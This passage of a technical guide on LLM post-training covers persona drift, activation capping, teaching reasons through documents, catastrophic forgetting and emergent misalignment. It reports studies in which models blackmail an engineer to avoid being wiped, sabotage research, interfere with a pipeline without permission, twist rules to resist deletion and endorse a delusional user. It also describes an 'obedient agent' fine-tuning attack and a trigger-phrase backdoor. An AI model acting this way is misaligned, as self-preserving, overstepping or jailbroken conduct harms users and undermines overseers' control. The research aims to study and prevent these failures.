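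Some odd behaviour also makes sense if the Assistant draws on human and fictional characters. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. When researchers wrote the start of a Claude Opus 4 response so that it mentioned a secret goal, the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

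Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the model after post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil a persona's values in a model from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

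Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any human character. For example, models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and meaningless strings can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limited ability, much as a novelist who is bad at physics may write an unconvincing physicist. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any behaviour that doesn't fit could count as poor simulation. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests a more testable prediction that much of a post-trained model's behaviour should be understandable from its base model.

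#### Does anything outside the persona drive behaviour?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether goal-directed behaviour comes from the language model itself or only from the characters it simulates. At one extreme, the model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the model is like a simulation engine, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters. In between, training could create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a generally knowledgeable model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a character who lies, or to switch to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system as a whole misleads the user even though no character lies.

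Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the result that selected the harmless problem 88% of the time, and the other result 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model gave each result a probability of around 50%, so post-training had affected text outside the Assistant's turns. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits influence everything the model writes, and the experiment does not settle which is true. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training runs would give non-persona behaviour more opportunity to develop.

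### Drift in long conversations

If post-training selects one character from many, the others remain available and a conversation can bring them out. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They averaged the activations from responses that were in character, then did the same for the model's default responses. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

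$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

Projecting a new response's activations onto $v$ shows how close the response is to the default Assistant. Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When Qwen was steered away from the Assistant end and prompted to be an economist, its output included a claim that it was born in São Paulo.

The experiments on drift used other language models to play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. In coding and writing help, all three models stayed close to the Assistant persona. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted far from it with all three simulated users. The models drifted most after messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability, pushed the model to reflect on its own processes, demanded an account of its experience, or asked it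 to write in a particular voice. They stayed close to the persona after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits.

The user's latest message largely predicted where the next response would fall on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but it poorly predicted the change from the previous response ($R^2$ of 0.10). This suggests that a response's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before, although that message itself depends on the conversation so far. Ordinary requests can also bring a model back to the Assistant range. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker of inside information, then returned to that range after several practical questions. It had complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

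Drift can cause harm. Qwen told a simulated user with delusions, whose family was worried, that they weren't losing touch with reality. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In a separate test of Qwen, the researchers asked it to play a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. Responses further from the Assistant were more often followed by harmful ones, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The relationship is only moderate because distance doesn't measure what the model has moved towards. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful responses when playing the demon.

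Fifteen turns may be too few to show that coding is safe from drift. The *ContextEcho* benchmark (2026) is designed to measure persona drift in much longer coding sessions. Personas that exist only in a prompt can also fade quickly. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Li and colleagues proposed that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

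### Activation capping and its costs

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the projection onto the axis. With $v$ scaled to length 1, they replace the activations $h$ at selected layers by

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

If the minimum $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 7, nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the formula adds $2v$ to raise it to 5. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in both cases. The researchers set $\tau$ near the average projection for the default Assistant and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

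Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that use a role to draw out harmful answers. It did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the harmful conversations with the same user messages, the capped models responded more safely, for example by suggesting that an isolated user seek contact with other people.

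Many of the attacks would still work with capping. Without it, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, and a 60% reduction leaves about 26% to 35%. The researchers also reported the best of many settings they compared on these tests, so capping may work less well on new prompts. The method needs access to the model's activations while it runs, which users of a commercial interface usually don't have.

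Capping could also suppress a persona that a developer has deliberately trained to differ from the default. Traits such as "sarcastic" and "flippant", for example, are among those least like Llama's default Assistant. To avoid this, the developer would probably have to calculate a new axis from the trained model's own responses.

### What this implies for multi-turn training data

Lu and colleagues worked with finished models and didn't test whether different training data would reduce drift, but their findings suggest which conversations to include. A set of coding questions and short factual requests would mostly contain messages that already keep a model in character. The café set should also include a conversation in which an owner says this is their last chance and they can't sleep. The model's reply in that demonstration should be sympathetic and still explain that the takings won't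 cover the rent.

The final message of a training conversation probably matters more than the number of turns, because the latest message predicts the model's position well. Many short conversations that end in a difficult message may therefore be more useful than a few very long ones. The training set still needs some long conversations, because a model trained only on short ones may behave differently when the context is long.

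Some training conversations should include earlier replies that are out of character. Clean demonstrations never show the model how to continue from its own out-of-character replies, which is a case of distribution shift. The two-turn test by Maiya and colleagues suggests a simple way to build such examples. The untrained model writes the early replies, including the flattering ones, and the last reply is a demonstration that returns to the persona. The loss should cover only the last reply.

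Other examples should show when the assistant can depart from its persona. Writing in a character's voice moved models away from the Assistant, but users often have good reasons to ask for it. If the assistant resisted such requests in every demonstration, the model could become useless for fiction. A better demonstration would show the assistant writing a villain's speech and then answering the next question as itself.

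The source of the user's messages also matters. Conversations between two copies of a model are easy to generate, but they can become repetitive. Ko and Geiping ran debates of up to 20 turns and found that each model talking to itself settled into its own characteristic region of responses across 20 topics, even without assigned sides. Anthropic had earlier reported that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved towards philosophy, mutual gratitude and finally near-wordless symbols. SFT on such endings would teach them as part of the persona. Maiya and colleagues stopped their conversations at ten turns because longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to understand. Using messages from real users, or from several different models, reduces the risk.

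A developer can measure drift without access to activations. *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated persona the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation at different points in a conversation. It converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and calculates

$$\text{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}(\text{emb}(r_t),\text{emb}(r_0)),$$

where $r_0$ is the answer at the start, $r_t$ is the answer at turn $t$ and $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance between them. For the café assistant, a useful question would be what it thinks is the plan's biggest problem. The developer can ask it in a separate copy of the conversation at each turn, so that the question doesn't affect what follows. A large distance can also have a good cause, such as a corrected rent figure, so a person should read the conversations that score highest before removing them from the training set.

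## Teaching the reasons for a behaviour

A demonstration can show only the right action or also explain why it is right. The café assistant, for example, could keep its objection about the rent without explaining why, or it might add that signing the lease didn't change the forecast takings and that false encouragement could cost the owner their savings. A filter that only checks whether the assistant kept its objection would accept both responses. But they may teach different things, and the difference would show in situations the training set doesn't cover, such as when a student wants praise for a weak essay.

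The most detailed experiments on this come from Anthropic's work on its own Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found large gains from training on responses accompanied by explanations, and also from training on documents about how Claude should behave. Other groups have since confirmed some of the gains from documents, but found them easy to undo.

### The tests and the suspected cause

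Each test puts the model in a fictional dilemma where misbehaving would help it reach its goal. In the best-known test, the model is an email agent. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the other two tests, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these set-ups honeypots, and the misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

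Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chat without tool use. They think the model treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as AIs do in fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The misalignment rate also fell slightly during RL on safety data, which suggests that faulty rewards weren't the cause.

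### Bare refusals and explained refusals

The team first tried demonstrations that closely resembled the tests. They generated about 10,000 honeypot transcripts (30 million tokens) and used an LLM judge to keep those in which the assistant refused the bait. SFT on these lowered Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on the three tests from 22% to 15%. The gain was small, given that every demonstration showed the right action in a very similar situation.

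They then generated the responses by context distillation. The best temporary instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when the team cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

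Two sample transcripts show the instruction's effect. Without it, an assistant that assesses boat repairs analyses its goals at length and then rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. With it, an assistant facing a similar temptation lists its reasons for not falsifying performance data and plans to object through proper channels. The explanations appeared in the visible response because the team had turned off the model's separate thinking for all these datasets.

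This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The instruction also asked for honesty and deference to people, so the responses contain more of the wanted values and sometimes a different action, such as an open objection. A cleaner experiment would keep every action the same and add or remove only the explanation.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

The most efficient dataset put the user, rather than the AI, in the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant, which has no reason to protect itself in this conversation, declines to choose a threshold, explains why an earlier automated blackout matters to the decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

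Three million tokens of this advice brought the misalignment rate down to about 1%. Honeypot transcripts reached the same rate only when the team used the best instruction and about 85 million tokens, or 28 times as much data. The advice came from a six-step process:

1. Split Claude's constitution into sections.
2. For each section, generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
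3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite it, for instance to remove background that no real user would give.
5. Generate a response under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response.

Leaving out step 4 gave a rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 gave 19%. Step 5 already used a temporary instruction, so the instruction alone seems to have achieved little here, although a temporary instruction had produced most of the gain on the honeypot data. The final rewrite could change the reasons, the advice or the tone, so the ablation shows that the step matters but not which change was responsible.

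At Google DeepMind, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) adapted this process to Gemini 3 Flash. They also considered critique and rewriting the most important stage, though they didn't run full ablations. If money is short, they suggest using an expensive model only for that stage.

### How training close to a test hides a fault

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of test runs and in 20% of runs across many untested dilemmas. The test result then accurately reflects how the model behaves elsewhere. After training on transcripts that resemble the test, the model might misbehave in 1% of test runs and 18% of the others. The fault is almost as common as before, but the developer can no longer detect it reliably with the test.

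Anthropic similarly found that training on honeypot transcripts lowered the rate of misbehaviour on honeypot tests but didn't improve results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. The model trained on advice scored best on that assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. These released models differ in many ways, so the controlled comparison of training data is better evidence.

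Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on synthetic honeypots, so its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. The later models weren't trained on them, but passing a few scenarios doesn't rule out failures in others. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new failures and found that Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with a research pipeline without permission in 13 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time. Because they were looking for failures, this rate isn't an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

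Training directly on a fault still makes sense when the fault is narrow. If an order extractor puts a greeting before its JSON record, examples without the greeting address the whole problem. Blackmail, by contrast, is probably one sign of a broader fault.

### Teaching through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories. These texts don't use the chat template. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, then ran a small round of SFT on general chat so the models could hold a conversation.

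To make the documents varied, Claude first listed about 100 types and split these into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted documents for each subtype, a fresh copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote them, and a final filter scored them against the constitution. The prompts prohibited invented facts about the outside world, which the model would otherwise learn along with the constitution. The prompts also called for some documents to be neutral or critical.

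The team converted each set of documents into chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with a lightly rephrased document. Models trained on the original documents did better on factual questions about the constitution than models trained on the chats, and made up less about it. The difference was small on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and learn from chats mainly how to use those facts. Training on chats in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts could teach a model to make things up. They haven't tested this explanation.

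Stories can also describe a character's motives and decisions. Adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles criticism, sets boundaries and stays calm reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether these themes matter or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would work. Training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the team increased the data to 350 million tokens.

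A model could memorise the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled more of it tended to blackmail less, but a larger document set could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda saw recall improve well before behaviour did. Their early models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

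### Documents that change what demonstrations teach

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether training a model on documents about a model spec before SFT changes what it learns from the demonstrations that follow. In their simplest experiment, the SFT data expressed only preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have those preferences because they value affordable things, because they like American things, or for no wider reason.

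The team wrote a spec for each of the two values and trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each. They then gave both copies identical SFT on the cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a result of the value, and that mentioning both in the same documents wasn't enough.

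The team also tested agents that could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid replacement. For these tests, the spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations with written reasoning. One of the researchers says in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that these experiments used models that had already had instruction training, because the team wanted to know if the method would help finished models.

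Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, independently tested the released checkpoints and got similar misalignment rates:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

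After training on 41 million tokens of documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to match the results of demonstrations alone. This comparison doesn't count the document tokens. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show any benefit from them.

#### Reasons or more detailed rules

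Li and colleagues more directly compared explaining rules with adding detail to them. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added many subrules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference was in how often models twisted a rule to justify harm, for example by arguing that the rules forbade their own deletion because it was irreversible. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is better evidence for explanations than the honeypot comparison because the two longer specs were similar in length, but it also shows that some of the benefit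 can come from greater detail.

### When the documents and demonstrations disagree

The cheese result has held up less well than the agent result. Documents about American values could make a model more pro-American even without the cheese data. To find out whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese data, Baines and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

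where $T$ is how often a model expresses the value. Suppose $T$ is 50% with neither kind of training, 55% with cheese data, 70% with documents and 75% with both. Then $\Delta$ is zero, because the two effects simply add up. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were compatible with zero. The Llama model showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the variation may be noise.

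Contradictory demonstrations caused a bigger problem. When 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 contradicted the spec, the misalignment rate after document training rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents it was 65%, so they still offered some protection. At 20% contradictory demonstrations, the model trained on documents returned to its rate before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only at 80%.

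The same group built a fictional task in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages, choosing either the cheapest crew or the one a charter selects. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about one approach or the other, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which both approaches chose the same crew. When the approaches later disagreed, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the demonstrations with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. An imperfect judge could easily leave that many bad examples in a dataset.

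The documents also gave only partial help with rules that the demonstrations never covered. The demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples. Some of the apparent learning from descriptions may therefore come from the worked examples.

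These experiments test the use of documents more stringently than the teaching of reasons, because the charter documents had to show that the clerk's aim was to apply the charter exactly, and that aim gives no reason for any particular clause. Baines and colleagues also note that their task is simple, that most conditions had one training run, and that large developers may have better methods.

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda got more encouraging results from a set-up closer to Anthropic's. Chat demonstrations in the style of the advice data improved Gemini 3 Flash on all four tests, which included long adversarial conversations and agents using tools. Documents helped on most of the tests, but the team spent weeks on failed attempts that often damaged the model's general abilities. An early set of chat demonstrations taught the model to ask for clarification so often that it did so even when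 asked "What is 1+1?". Each example looked reasonable, and the problem was visible only across the whole set. Similarly, if every café demonstration explains why the assistant is keeping its objection, the model may start explaining itself when someone asks for the opening hours.

### Whether the gains last through reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

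1. SFT on general chat and agent data.
2. Constitutional documents, then the same SFT.
3. Constitutional documents, then SFT on high-quality responses about avoiding harm.
4. Constitutional documents, then SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs.

All four then went through RL in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic reports that the better-behaved versions kept their lead throughout, in avoiding misconduct and in acting admirably. This was a favourable test, since the rewards encouraged much the same behaviour as the documents. Anthropic doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the RL environments rewarded cheating.

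The variety of the RL environments also mattered. In another experiment, the team added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat environments. The tools were never useful for the task and the users' messages stayed the same, but honeypot results improved faster than with the plain environments. Some of the gain on agent tests may therefore come simply from making safety training look more like agent work.

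RL without a safety aim gave a different result. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs in fictional dilemmas. One version trained on documents in which the AI behaved well, another on documents in which it behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on maths, code and reasoning. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions similar to their scenarios, but the three versions had about the same average score on agent tests. The documents gave the AI's reasons, but they described isolated scenarios rather than a spec, and the later training included no safety data to build on them.

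In the crew task, Baines and colleagues compared SFT and RL on cases where profit and the charter agreed. After SFT, a Gemma model trained on the charter documents chose the charter's crew 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew. So asking a model to explain its principles is a poor way to check whether it still follows them after RL. The developer has to test what the model does when following them means giving something up.

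## Unintended changes from narrow training data

Most fine-tuning sets cover a small part of what a model does, but the updates change weights that the model uses for everything else. Suppose the office-supplies firm fine-tunes an assistant only on emails and order records. Afterwards, the assistant may be worse at maths, or it may help with a phishing email that it would have refused to write before. Its character may also change in conversations unrelated to orders. A model can have one of these faults without the others, so the developer has to measure each one before and after training.

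### Lost abilities

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, some with SFT and some with RL. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached similar scores on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their earlier ability and the SFT models lost much more, especially after training on maths.

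The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the starting policy $\pi_0$ and the trained policy $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

A developer can calculate this KL divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. To compare it with other predictors of forgetting, the team took a small image classifier trained to label digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, across training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

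The digit task also helps explain why RL stays close to the starting policy. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the classifier gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.2 and the odd digits 0.3 in total. If training removes the odd answers and keeps the even ones in proportion, "4" ends at 0.71 and "8" at 0.29. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $\log_2(1/0.7)\approx 0.51$ bits. If the SFT labels always say "8", the classifier becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.2)\approx 2.32$ bits. In general, if $p$ is the old distribution and $q$ gives all its probability to a set $A$ of correct answers, then

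$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_A) + \log\frac{1}{p(A)},$$

where $p_A$ is $p$ restricted to $A$ and rescaled. The last term is the same for every $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q=p_A$. Sampling from the model and keeping the correct answers gives exactly this distribution. RL repeatedly takes small steps of this kind, whereas demonstrations can pull the model towards any correct answer, however unlikely it was before. This argument uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the predictor above, but on the image task that direction explained 93% of the variation.

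SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels that minimise the KL divergence, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL.

#### How much on-policy data helps

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using SFT data from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall on the other tasks, which included two safety tests, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

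| Task used for training | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

In most settings, removing the KL penalty from RL did not increase forgetting, so the team attributes the difference mainly to on-policy data. Fine-tuning on correct responses sampled once from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. When the team instead sampled a new set from the current model at the start of each epoch, Qwen models matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting.

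Context distillation also usually samples its responses once, before training, so it may not prevent forgetting either. The result is also hard to reconcile with the KL account, because correct samples from the initial model come from the distribution closest to that model. The forgetting may have occurred because the model saw at most five fixed responses to each prompt and learned those responses instead of the distribution they came from.

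Other results suggest that KL divergence is an imperfect predictor of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, although each comparison had only six models. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL divergence tracked forgetting under a method that searches by randomly changing the weights, but not under RL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests looking inside the model instead. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned science questions faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT damaged the attention-head circuits behind earlier abilities more. A sudden rise in KL divergence is a useful warning during a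 run, but the developer still has to test the old abilities directly.

#### Tokens that contradict a confident prediction

In SFT, the least likely tokens produce the largest gradients. A token can be unlikely because the model spreads probability over many options, or because it concentrates probability on a different one. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a "confident conflict". They found many such tokens in demonstrations from other sources and few in the model's own samples. Masking the tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks.

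A hard cut-off also removes useful training signal. Dropping the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy gave an average maths score of 65.6, compared with 69.3 for a softer version that multiplies each token's loss by a scaled entropy:

$$L = -\sum_t \tilde H_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde H_t = \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}.$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, so the weight runs from 0 to 1. The team fine-tuned three models on 19,000 maths examples. The table shows their average scores on three general tests:

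| Model | Before | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1 | 76.5 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 72.7 |

Entropy weighting kept maths scores within about one point of ordinary SFT. Most of the fall in Qwen3-4B's average score came from a single test of Chinese pronouns, so the average exaggerates how widespread the damage was. On tool-use data, entropy weighting reduced the drop in general scores from 6.3 points to 3.6.

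This method is less suitable for changing a habit. Suppose a model begins its reply to an invoice with "Sure" 98% of the time and with a brace 2% of the time. The entropy is about 0.10 with natural logarithms, which gives a weight of about 0.03. The developer most wants to teach the brace, but the method removes about 97% of that token's training signal. Diao and colleagues warn that their method isn't meant for training that has to override the model's confident predictions.

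### Weakened refusals

The best-known early evidence is in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on ordinary instruction data, without intending to make the models harmful. After training on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

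In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten conversations they had written, in which the assistant calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged any of the conversations. After ten epochs, the model gave harmful answers to 87.3% of the test requests when the prompt invoked this persona, up from zero before fine-tuning. A developer who trains an assistant to be agreeable should therefore include requests that it politely refuses in the training data.

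Newer models are still affected, although the size and direction of the change vary. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful training data did. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were based on. The medical models' safety scores were lower, at 4.50 compared with 5.60 for the 8-billion-parameter models and 4.85 compared with 6.40 for the 32-billion-parameter models.

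*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no consistent effect on safety. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts, and the average difference could easily be due to chance. One medical model was less safe than its counterpart in the smaller version but safer in the larger one. Developers therefore can't infer the effect of fine-tuning from the topic of the data and have to compare the same model before and after training.

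*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) offers an explanation for how fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model less safe. As training went on, the weights drifted steadily further along directions associated with dangerous behaviour. The paper scores each training example by how much it contributes to this drift, so developers can find the riskiest ones. The method depends on the starting model being sensitive to these directions.

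### Emergent misalignment

The third side effect is a change in how a model behaves on topics that the training data never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 conversations in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without saying so. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

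In the most informative control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for example for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples almost never gave misaligned answers, so the code alone can't explain the change. This fits the persona selection model, because secretly sabotaging a user's program is evidence of a malicious character, while providing insecure code on request for a class is not. The effect also differs from simply losing the tendency to refuse. A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

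Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it in several more domains and linked it to an internal feature that is active on text by morally questionable characters.

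Rates of misalignment vary a lot between models and questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained on the same insecure code gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. Every demonstration in the original experiment was bad, whereas accidental contamination would typically leave a few bad examples among many good ones. When OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect examples, broad misalignment appeared only once the incorrect share reached a threshold, which ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the domain. A low overall rate can also hide misalignment that appears only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and its broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger.

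### Inoculation prompting

The control with the security class suggests a remedy. If a dataset contains an unwanted trait that is hard to remove, the developer can add an instruction that asks for the trait, train on the altered prompts, and omit the instruction when the model is used. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It is the reverse of context distillation, which removes the instruction before training.

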